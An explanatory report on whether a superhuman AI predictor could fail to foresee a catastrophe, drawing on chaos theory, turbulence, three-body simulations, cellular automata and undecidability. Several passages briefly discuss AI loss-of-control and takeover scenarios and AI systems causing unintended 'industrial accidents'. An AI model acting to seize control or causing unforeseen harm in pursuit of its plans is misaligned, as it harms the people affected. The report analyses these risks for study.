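# Limits of foresight for superhuman predictors in complex and novel systems

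## What it would mean for a superhuman predictor to be surprised

Foresight here means assigning a sensible probability to an outcome early enough to change how one acts. Its limits are the conditions under which a predictor, however capable, fails to anticipate an outcome. Physicists, statisticians, ecologists and engineers have long studied these limits, mostly for human forecasters and hand-built models. An AI system might one day predict nearly everything better than any person does, and people might let it act on its predictions. Could such a system still cause a disaster that it had not anticipated?

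### The competence argument

One line of reasoning holds that a system of that kind would not be caught out. It has three premises:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes great ability.
2. Great ability includes good prediction, because a plan works only if the planner can tell what each step will do.
3. An agent that predicts a disaster it does not want will avoid it.

If all three hold, an agent able to cause a catastrophe would foresee it, and so would not cause one by accident. This is the competence argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a well-known related argument in 2018, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He was answering stories in which a machine pursues a badly worded goal to ruinous lengths, such as flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker objected that these stories need a machine clever enough to rewire brains and yet "so imbecilic that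 it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". His objection concerns how well the machine understands what people mean. The competence argument extends it to how well the machine can predict what the world will do. This is a larger claim, because a wrong guess about a reaction nobody has run is hardly an elementary blunder.

The same Popular Science essay contains a reason to doubt the extension. Pinker says that a real knower has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and that running an algorithm faster does not replace the testing. If he is right, general skill does not guarantee a good forecast in the particular domain where the disaster occurs.

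What follows examines the premise about prediction, especially the step from "predicts well enough to act powerfully" to "predicts this disaster". A person can know exactly how to fell a tree without knowing that its roots hold up the riverbank. Power can also come more from position than from skill. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that fairly limited systems become hard to control once people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. Some people who accept all this still expect mistakes to vanish at extreme levels of capability, as one commenter did in the forum discussion of *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*. Whether the agent would care about the disaster depends on its goals, which are outside the scope of this report.

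Failed foresight is only one possible cause of an unintended catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats intent and competence as separate dimensions, and describes a loss of control in which one system competently carries out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not it intended that outcome. Erratic behaviour is another possible cause. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error varies randomly between attempts and how much is consistently in one direction. They concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the random error, and that future systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour. An erratic system can do harm even if it perfectly forecasts the effects of every action. The surprise relevant to the competence argument is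 that of a system that acts exactly as it planned but does not foresee the results.

### Laplace's ideal predictor

Discussions of prediction usually compare real predictors with an imaginary one, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Laplace took the image from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that several historical comets were a single returning one, and Alexis Clairaut, after calculating the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, predicted that it would next pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the comet's return as a triumph of the method. He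 held that a molecule of air follows a path just as fixed as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, which later writers called Laplace's demon. His passage introduces a book about probability, the tool of those who know only part of the facts. It was not a promise about science, though some later writers read it that way.

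Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, divided the demon's ability into three powers. It can carry out any computation arbitrarily fast, it knows the true laws by which the system changes, and it observes the exact starting state. More and faster chips bring a predictor closer to the first power. Knowledge of the laws and starting state comes from instruments and experiments, where a superhuman system gains less from thinking faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that any experiment too complex to simulate precisely, such as one on an organism or an economy, has to run at the pace of the physical world.

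### How foresight fails

A predictor can be surprised in one way for each of the demon's powers it lacks. If it learns from data and acts on its own forecasts, it can also be surprised in other ways.

| What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| The starting state is not measured well enough | A billiards player sees where every ball lies, but not finely enough to say where they will stop after ten collisions. |
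| The computation takes too long | A courier with forty stops cannot compare every possible route before the van has to leave. |
| A mechanism is missing from the model | A homeowner seals every draught to save heat, and mould spreads because damp air can no longer escape. |
| The data never covered the regime | A driver with twenty years on dry roads brakes on black ice for the first time. |
| The harm is too rare or too slow to show in a trial | A mattress feels fine in the shop and hurts the back after a year. |
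| The predictor's own actions, or other intelligent agents, change the outcome | A navigation app reports a clear road, drivers switch to it, and it jams. |

More accurate measurement helps the billiards player but doesn't help with the mould. In a chaotic deterministic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. This makes the measurement problem severe, but a predictor can often handle it by giving probabilities instead of a single answer. A mechanism missing from the predictor's model is harder to handle, as Frigg and colleagues showed with a simulated fish pond.

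Let *r* be the number of fish as a fraction of what the pond can hold. An imperfect model predicts that next week's value will be 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true law gives a slightly different value, never more than 0.005 away over a single week. One forecaster has the true law and another has the imperfect model. Neither knows the starting value exactly, so each runs the same 1,024 plausible starting values forward and treats the spread of results as probabilities. After four weeks the two forecasts still overlap fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the forecaster with the imperfect model considers outcomes that don't happen very likely and the actual outcome very unlikely. The forecaster with the true law remains uncertain, but their probabilities stay informative throughout.

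Researchers disagree about how far the pond example generalises. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, with various co-authors, has rejected the argument in at least four publications. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) replied that the criticisms fail, though they limit their own claim to models whose behaviour is unstable under small changes to their equations. Many useful models don't have this instability, so whether the argument applies must be checked for each model.

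Past success is no guide to unfamiliar regimes or rare harms. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that one should trust a theory only in the regimes where people have tested it. A rare harm can be missed by chance. Suppose a drug injures one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of showing no injuries, but among ten million later patients the drug would injure about a thousand. Even a superhuman predictor could not detect the harm from a trial count of zero, although it might predict the harm from knowledge of how the drug works.

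The jammed road suggests that a forecast can defeat itself. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this fatal to economic forecasting, because any authoritative forecast would alter the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts the classic reply to Morgenstern: if outcomes vary continuously with the forecast, some forecast will come true even after it is announced. Suppose the default rate equals 5% plus half of whatever the bank predicts. A prediction of 6% leads to a rate of 8%, but a prediction of 10% leads to a rate of 10%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) strengthens the reply by showing that a predictor can always find such self-consistent forecasts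 efficiently, though they are not always desirable. The bank could correctly forecast 10% and still not know that a different lending policy would have ruined fewer people.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that the reply carries over to a powerful AI system released among people, institutions and other AI systems. They argue that such a release creates situations with no precedent in any data, that the others adapt to being predicted, and that the number of joint responses grows too fast to model. In their limiting case, a system can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. Genewein and colleagues answer that a very general learner need not have this limit in principle, because the range of tasks that defines general intelligence already includes changing and cooperative settings. They accept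 that high scores on mostly static tests would not be enough in practice.

### Probability, calibration and the edge of the data

A superhuman predictor that fell short of Laplace's ideal would make probability forecasts, which assign numbers between 0 and 1 to possible outcomes. These numbers depend on what the forecaster knows. In an example of Laplace's, one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white. With the contents of the urns unchanged, the chance of drawing black from the third urn is 1/3 for someone who knows nothing more, 1/2 for someone who has learned that the first urn holds white balls, and 1 for someone who knows that the first two do. A forecast of 1/3 is sensible for someone who knows nothing more, even if the ball turns out to be black.

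Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, the forecasts are well calibrated. They may still be useless as warnings, because in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is just as well calibrated without checking that day's conditions.

The training distribution is the range of situations represented in the data a model learned from. Suppose a model learned house prices from sales of homes between 50 and 200 square metres. A 90-square-metre flat is within that range, but a 4,000-square-metre castle is out of distribution. The model may still estimate the castle's price, perhaps with no sign that the estimate could be unreliable.

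An unknown unknown is an outcome or mechanism that is missing from the predictor's list of possibilities, so it gets no explicit probability. Someone planning a picnic might allow 20% for rain, 5% for illness and 5% for car trouble, and so expect a 70% chance of a pleasant afternoon. If they haven't considered that there could be a wasps' nest under the table, the 70% is too high by the probability of that happening. Adding 3% for "anything else" improves the estimate but doesn't help them identify the nest as a risk.

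### Missing the details and missing the disaster

A skier who knows that a slope is dangerous today can choose another, even though no one can predict which snow crystal will start an avalanche, or at what minute. Similarly, a planner needs only enough warning to choose a different action, and can do without most of the details that theoretical limits make unpredictable.

This requirement can be undemanding. Suppose a plan would bring a gain of 1 but could cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000. A planner that rejects any plan whose expected loss exceeds its gain will reject this one if it puts the chance of disaster above 0.1%. If the true chance is 5%, forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20% all lead to the same safe decision. The plan goes ahead only if the forecast is 0.1% or lower, which is at least fifty times too low. A planner can easily make an error that large by overlooking a mechanism that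 could cause the disaster, but seldom by getting an ordinary detail wrong.

This strongly supports optimism about superhuman foresight, as do two other sources. Heninger and Johnson, who argue for firm ceilings on prediction, allow that in simpler chaotic systems the statistics remain predictable even when individual events are not. Trivedi and colleagues describe the reactions of people and institutions to a new AI system as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". But a useful warning must also distinguish riskier plans from safer ones. A planner that attaches a vague 1% risk to every unfamiliar plan will either do nothing new, which has consequences too, or learn to ignore the figure. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, so even the odds can't be predicted.

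### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorems apply most widely, because they hold for every predictor that meets their assumptions, including those nobody has built. But they are hard to apply to a particular disaster. Genewein and colleagues list limits that physics, imperfect observation, the resources computation requires, and logic place on any superintelligence, but concede that the list does not easily settle whether such a system could, say, cure ageing. They note that many limits on computation describe the worst case, and that approximate answers often work well in practice.

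Experiments on learned predictors, which are machine learning models that forecast from patterns in data, measure performance in specific cases rather than the worst case. They can show whether accuracy on familiar cases carries over to unfamiliar ones, and whether a model's confidence drops when it should. The results apply to the systems tested, and a later system may not share any weaknesses found.

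Case histories show that experts were surprised and, where the records are good, which fact they lacked and whether they could have found it beforehand. The standard example is Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that was far more powerful than predicted. Writers choose such cases because something went wrong, so we can't count them to estimate how often predictions fail. A superhuman predictor might also have spotted the missing fact in data the experts already had.

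Long-run records of forecasts and engineering failures can show how often surprises occur and whether they became rarer as methods improved. But people with better methods also attempt harder things, so the records mix the two effects. A rate of ordinary failures is also not enough to establish the probability of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki make this distinction for research on existing AI systems, which can establish particular failure modes but not, by itself, how likely extinction is. For an unforeseen effect to become a catastrophe, the harm must spread and whatever might have stopped it must fail, and each of those steps needs its own evidence.

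## Theory: what chaos rules out and what it leaves open

Even a forecaster who knows the exact laws of a chaotic system eventually loses track of it, because any error in the measured starting state grows exponentially. Let *d*₀ be that first error and λ the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow. After a time *t* the error is about

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ · exp(λ*t*)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance *D*. Solving for that moment gives

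*T* = (1/λ) · ln(*D*/*d*₀)

If *D* is the largest error the system allows, *T* is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics.

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement adds little time. Suppose the error in the forecast position of a drifting buoy doubles every day, and a recovery ship needs the position to within a kilometre. If the crew know the starting position to within a metre, the forecast lasts ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in that measurement adds another ten days, so knowing the position to within a millimetre gives them twenty days, and knowing it to within a thousandth of a millimetre gives them thirty.

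A more sophisticated forecasting method does not remove this limit. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey of research on electricity grids, treats the horizon as a bound on every predictor. It discusses work by Mohamed and colleagues on daily peak demand in Tunisia, where the horizon shortens as more people use electric cooling. Better data would still help a little by making *d*₀ smaller. In *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling* (2026), learned models forecast the drag on a cylinder in a turbulent flow from readings at the most informative points on its surface. Their performance decayed exponentially with how far ahead they forecast, as expected.

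### Pinball and black holes

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked out the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and rebounds perfectly. Now shift its path sideways by a tiny distance *d*:

1. The ball hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
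2. Reflection doubles this angle, so the old and new paths separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. The ball travels at least *L* to the next disk, by which time the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart.

With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm in twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could strike the centre of a disk that the other misses.

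By the same arithmetic, a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer and allows about twelve. A superhuman engineer could therefore forecast four times as many bounces as a careful human one, but hardly any more than that. Heninger attributes the final limit to quantum mechanics, because fixing a ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. For an 80-gram ball, however, that principle alone would allow placement far finer than an atom's width, enough to forecast roughly ten more bounces. Any physical limit on precision therefore keeps the number of predictable bounces small, which matters more than the exact figure of twelve.

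Predicting motion under gravity can require even more precision. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three bodies of equal mass from 1,212 starting arrangements. They started the bodies at rest, ran each simulation until one body escaped, and then ran it backwards. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting point. At about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, half of the simulations did not. This fraction halved with roughly every ten-billionfold gain in accuracy.

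The researchers applied the result to three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, starting about three light years apart. Up to 5% of such triples would need accuracy finer than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which distance has no clear meaning in known physics. The estimate covers only triples with no overall rotation, and the fraction could differ for others.

Whether chaos matters to a planner depends on how fast errors grow and how far ahead the plan reaches. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the time 1/λ. Boekholt and colleagues cite a figure of about five million years for the solar system, so chaos matters for the planets' fate over billions of years but not for next century's eclipses. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a time of typically less than a second for chaos among neurons.

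### When smaller errors grow faster

The formula for *T* sets no absolute limit, because the horizon keeps lengthening, however slowly, as measurement improves. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a much stricter limit for fluids such as the atmosphere. He argued that two almost identical states will, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random, and that better measurement cannot extend that time. According to *The real butterfly effect*, a review of the historical evidence, this is what Lorenz meant by "the butterfly effect", a phrase most people now use for ordinary chaos.

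Lorenz's argument depends on the atmosphere containing motions of many sizes. A cloud changes within minutes or hours, while a high-pressure system thousands of kilometres across lasts for days. Errors in small features therefore grow quickly and then spread to larger ones. If forecasters observe features half as large as before, they can predict further ahead only by the time an error takes to spread from the new smallest size to the old one. The next halving adds less time, because smaller features change faster.

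Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, express the prediction horizon as the sum of the times errors take to spread through eddies of each size. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies its characteristic time by about 0.63. If errors take 5 days to spread through the largest eddies, they take 3.15 days for eddies half as large, 1.98 days for the next size down, and so on. The first five sizes give a horizon of 12.2 days, and adding the infinitely many smaller sizes brings the total to only 13.5 days. In Lorenz's model, with values chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, the horizon was about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

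Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, looked for this pattern in published results from the US global weather model. They found the growth rate rose as the error shrank, in proportion to *E*^(−0.63), where *E* is the error as a fraction of its maximum. Their fit implies that even a nearly perfect starting measurement gives a horizon of about 16 days. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth, using a rate chosen to give the same horizon for a starting error of 10%.

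| Starting error (share of maximum) | Horizon with ordinary exponential growth | Horizon with the growth Brisch and Kantz found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 24.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 36.5 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.0001% | 72.9 days | 15.9 days |

This evidence comes from a single weather model, and Brisch and Kantz read the data points off a published graph. The theory also has gaps. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* described whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have a strict horizon as an open problem tied to a million-dollar prize. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that scientists widely accept Lorenz's theory but have objected to his model, chiefly because it treats the atmosphere as two-dimensional. *Long range predictability of atmospheric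 flows* (2001) found that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many small motions can make the largest ones more predictable.

Valadão and colleagues explain why the horizon is firm in practice even if it is not mathematically strict. Viscosity smooths out the tiniest eddies, so below their size errors grow exponentially again, and reducing them does extend the forecast. But for a typical wind, extending the forecast by even the lifetime of one large eddy would require a starting error below one part in 10^13,000. The random thermal motion of air molecules would hide differences far larger than that. AI weather models might still bring forecasts closer to the horizon, but better pattern-finding cannot supply the missing detail about the air's starting state.

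### Do these limits put a ceiling on intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue from such results that, beyond a certain point, more intelligence helps little in a chaotic system, so some skills have a low ceiling for any mind. AI Impacts gives three games as examples. Most people already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, the strength of computers shows that humans were far below the best possible play. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot through more than a few bounces off the disks. AI Impacts also mocks stories in which an AI gains control of factories through a long chain of events, set off by a remark that slightly alters someone's tone of voice in a later conversation. Some link in such a chain would depend on chaotic details that no intelligence could predict.

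In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect skill at processing information to help less as plans reach further ahead, because complex models eventually do no better than rules of thumb. They therefore expect AI to have a large advantage over human engineers but not over human chief executives. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above but earned three times as much.

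This evidence is weak. AI Impacts, which is sympathetic to the argument, notes that the Swedish figures would look the same if companies traded some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. It also corrects the reasoning by pointing out that finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system can itself take great skill, so intelligence still helps, but each further increase helps less. And it doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that chaos does not make unpredictable.

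Another objection is that if the argument ruled out powerful AI, it would also rule out what people have already achieved among the same chaotic systems. People have landed on the moon and returned safely even though the solar system is chaotic, because the trip took days and errors in predicting the planets' positions take millions of years to grow large. A calculation about bouncing balls can't show that a superhuman planner would have little advantage over people. That would require showing that people have already found most of the world's predictable structure.

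### What can be predicted after the horizon

A forecast of the odds may still be good after a forecast of one particular path has become useless. Boekholt and colleagues compared two sets of three-body simulations, one with modest accuracy and one 10⁶⁴ times more accurate. The same starting arrangement could last for very different times in the two sets, but the distributions of lifetimes were so similar that a statistical test could not distinguish them.

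Trani, Leigh and colleagues found the same thing in encounters between a pair of bodies and a third body (*Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, 2024). A much more precise program changed the outcomes of many individual simulations, but it changed the share of simulations in which each body escaped by less than 0.5%.

A forecaster who assumes that a system is entirely chaotic can miss predictable cases and get the overall probabilities wrong. A leading statistical theory of three-body encounters assumes that chaos erases all trace of how they began. It predicted that the lightest body would escape in 64% of cases and the heaviest in 11%. In a million simulations, the figures were 43% and 27%. The theory failed because 37% of the starting conditions were not chaotic. In those, the group usually broke up after one close encounter, and neighbouring starting positions led to the same body escaping.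 In other set-ups, the share of these regular cases ranged from 28% to 84%.

Learned predictors do not automatically get the statistics right. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should judge models that forecast from a series of past values on their long-run behaviour, because comparing individual paths becomes meaningless after a while. Many of the tested models settled into a constant value or a repeating cycle when run for long enough, which a chaotic system never does. Such a model would eventually give zero probability to every extreme. The forecaster with the imperfect law in Frigg and colleagues' fish pond example had a similar problem, which running more starting values would not have corrected.

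### Planning around chaos and controlling it

Professional pinball players rarely need to predict a dozen bounces. As Heninger acknowledges, they catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They avoid the disks where possible. A limit on prediction is therefore weaker evidence of a limit on achievement, because a capable planner can choose plans whose success doesn't depend on unpredictable details. For example, a builder in a stormy region can build a house that will survive the next gale without knowing when it will come.

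Frequent correction can also replace a long forecast. Suppose a device tracks the ball between the disks and nudges it after every bounce. If each nudge brings the ball to within a millimetre of the intended path, the error grows to only a few millimetres before the next nudge. The device can keep the ball near that path for as long as it works, and it only has to predict one bounce ahead. Some unstable systems can be stabilized without any forecast. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

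The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. The physicist Freeman Dyson later summarised a talk von Neumann gave around 1950 as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" (Today in Science History, *Unstable Quotes*). Sensitivity to small changes makes an unstable process hard to predict, but it also means that a small push can have a large effect. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but points out that they would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew.

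Control therefore requires continual access to the system, good enough measurements and a response faster than the errors grow. An agent that loses contact, or takes a step it can't reverse, has to rely on its forecast again. Feedback also corrects only what the agent measures, so a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees while the boiler leaks carbon monoxide into the house.

The critics of Heninger and Johnson are right that chaos need not make an AI system weak. Their best reason is that fast correction may be able to replace prediction, so an agent may reliably achieve its aims without seeing far ahead. But the competence argument infers foresight from power, and this possibility makes that inference less reliable, especially for effects the agent isn't monitoring.

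### What chaos means for accidents

Planners can usually guard against a danger even when chaos prevents them from predicting the specific event. No forecaster can predict the day next year when a hurricane will strike a particular port, but the record of past storms is enough to justify keeping fuel tanks away from the shore.

In a chaotic world, an agent may also cause particular disasters that it could not have predicted. Driving to work instead of walking disturbs the air, and so may change which town a storm hits months later. The smallest disturbances may not have this effect. In a simplified model of turbulence, Valadão and colleagues found that viscosity first shrinks a very small disturbance, sometimes until it is indistinguishable from thermal noise. If the disturbance does grow, driving is as likely to spare a town as to harm it. The harm is therefore not a failure of foresight,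 and a better predictor would have had no reason to advise against driving.

The exceptions are systems in which even the odds are hard to know. Heninger and Johnson describe non-stationary systems, whose statistics shift, and multistable systems, which can settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Some regularities may still hold in such systems, such as how a fluid's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes, but they may not be the ones a planner needs.

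In a hypothetical valley, the wind blows north for decades until a small disturbance makes it blow south for decades. A company with thirty years of records, all from the northward period, builds a chemical plant north of the town. Its estimates of wind speed, rainfall and storms could be well calibrated, yet it would give almost no probability to fumes drifting over the town for a generation. A predictor with accurate equations might discover the southward pattern by simulating many unfamiliar starting states, but one that learned only from the records would have no evidence of it. For some systems, no general method can determine whether a given starting state will ever lead to such a switch.

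## Theory: when the only way to know is to run the process

A forecaster who knows a system's laws and its exact starting state still has to work out what follows from them. Sometimes there is a shortcut, such as using division to calculate where a clock's hands will point a million minutes from now. Other processes seem to have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to carry out every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this property computational irreducibility.

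### An automaton to follow by hand

The standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

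Under Rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A block of black cells therefore loses one cell at each end per step. A predictor can calculate, without simulating each step, that a block of 1,001 cells will have 401 left after 300 steps.

Rule 110 is almost as simple. A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. All other cells keep their colour. A single black cell develops like this:

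| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□□□□■ |
| 1 | □□□□□□■■ |
| 2 | □□□□□■■■ |
| 3 | □□□□■■□■ |
| 4 | □□□■■■■■ |
| 5 | □□■■□□□■ |
| 6 | □■■■□□■■ |
| 7 | ■■□■□■■■ |

In longer runs, small patterns travel across a regular background and collide. With a suitable starting row, these collisions can carry out any calculation that a computer can. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore work for every computer program. Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that they knew of no other rule among the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible.

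Wolfram went much further, concluding from numerical experiments that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible. He argued that such processes are common in nature, which would explain why physicists struggle with complex systems. In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, he expects machine learning to help where a process has some exploitable regularity, but not to predict an irreducible process without working through its steps. His claim about nature remains a hypothesis, and irreducibility is hard even to define exactly, because the number of steps a calculation takes depends on the machine.

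Even when a process has no shortcut, a forecaster can predict it by running a copy faster than the original. If a row of a thousand lamps followed Rule 110 and changed once a second, an ordinary computer could work out the display a year ahead within minutes. The forecaster loses this advantage when the original is a large collection of atoms, because a computer needs many atoms to represent each one.

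### Questions that no calculation can settle

Running a copy shows what will happen by a given date, but it may never settle whether something will happen at all. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. It would run forever if the prediction was "stops", and stop if the prediction was "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and call a question undecidable if no procedure answers every case of it.

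The physicist Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that the same difficulty can arise in mechanics. He described a particle whose motion imitates a computer. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory, and the motion rearranges them as a program would. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region depends on whether the program ever stops. No general method can determine this, even from the particle's exact starting position.

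Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018) note in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* that when a system can simulate any computer, even its long-run statistics may be impossible to compute. For a planner, this could be worse than chaos, because the long-run odds in a chaotic system can often be calculated.

Robert Cardona and co-authors extended the idea to fluids in 2021. They constructed a steady flow in which no method can determine, for every starting point, whether a drifting particle will ever reach a given region. The construction is highly artificial because the fluid has no viscosity and they chose the geometry of the surrounding space to make the flow work.

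Moore's particle is no more realistic. Storing even a thousand bits in one coordinate requires a position accurate to about one part in 10³⁰¹, and undecidability requires unlimited memory and time. If the laws and the starting state were exactly known, a long enough calculation would tell an engineer whether a dam will fail within a century, because the question covers a limited time.

### Shortcuts at a larger scale

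A planner rarely needs to know the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether complicated automata become predictable under coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables.

Their clearest example is Rule 146, whose behaviour looks random. A cell will be black at the next step if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. They then divide the row into groups of three and count a group as black only if all its cells are black.

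| Step | Cells under Rule 146 | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | □□□ ■■■ ■■■ ■■■ □□□ | □■■■□ |
| 1 | □□■ □■■ ■■■ ■■□ ■□□ | |
| 2 | □■□ □□■ ■■■ ■□□ □■□ | |
| 3 | ■□■ □■□ ■■■ □■□ ■□■ | □□■□□ |

Three steps of Rule 146 change the groups exactly as one step of Rule 128 would. This holds for every starting row, so the shortcut for Rule 128 also predicts when large black blocks in Rule 146 will vanish.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Some of these versions are still complicated, so having one doesn't necessarily make a rule easy to predict. For Rule 110, the only simple version they found is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so a forecaster can safely predict that it will not appear after the start. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*,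 has a better example, a 14-colour automaton that can imitate any other. It has a four-colour version in which every cell keeps its colour, and this version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

More computing power would probably reveal more of these shortcuts. There are 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into black and white groups, excluding the two that put every block in the same group. For blocks of five, there are more than four billion. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all the possibilities only up to blocks of four, but a superhuman predictor could search much further. Their numerical experiments suggest that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, though they have not proved it. These automata are far simpler than most natural systems. However, the method requires an exact match, while a practical forecaster could accept an approximate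 one.

The system largely determines which coarse questions are easy to answer. In the table, the groups show the large block shrinking but omit the single black cells spreading outwards from it. If a black cell in the far left position meant that a pipe had burst, the coarse forecast would be correct at every step and give no warning. To foresee harm, a planner needs a shortcut that preserves the harmful event, and a shortcut good enough for carrying out the plan may omit it.

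### Noise can make the long run easier to compute

Braverman and colleagues studied systems in which a small random jump follows every step. The jumps make the next state harder to predict but can make the long-run statistics easier to compute. This is because an undecidable system such as Moore's has to store unlimited memory in ever finer digits of its state, and noise destroys the finest digits. If the state lies on a line one metre long and each jump is about a millimetre, only about a thousand positions can be told apart. Those positions can store about ten bits of memory, far too little to imitate every computer.

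Their basic theorem applies to a system whose state is a finite list of numbers, which stays within a bounded region and follows a law that an algorithm can compute. At each step, the system is equally likely to land anywhere within a small ball around the state the law predicts. For almost every size of ball, an algorithm can compute the possible long-run distributions to any accuracy. If there is only one such distribution and the law is quick to compute, each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the running time by at most a fixed factor. If the noise is instead bell-shaped and the law meets a further condition, digits finer than the noise take much less time to compute.

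This is a strong reply to examples like Moore's, because no natural system is free of noise. But an answer that is computable in principle may still take too long to compute. For example, ten variables with a thousand distinguishable values each have 10³⁰ combinations. Long-run statistics can also be the wrong statistics for a particular decision. In the valley where the wind reverses every few decades, they would give the share of time each direction prevails over many centuries, but the builders of the chemical plant need to know the wind's direction over the next thirty years.

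Digital computers are an exception, because engineers design them to correct small disturbances before they build up. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that a computer with unlimited storage would withstand noise and still have undecidable behaviour. Their theorem does not cover such a computer, because no finite list of numbers could describe its state. They conjecture that noise removes undecidability from every finite system, but have not proved this in general. A real computer has limited storage, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but someone may still have to run the program to find out what it does.

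### Predicting oneself or an equal

By Turing's diagonal argument, announcing some forecasts makes them false. If a driver is told which of two roads they will take and always takes the other, no announced forecast can be correct, however intelligent the forecaster. The forecaster could keep the forecast secret or prepare for both roads.

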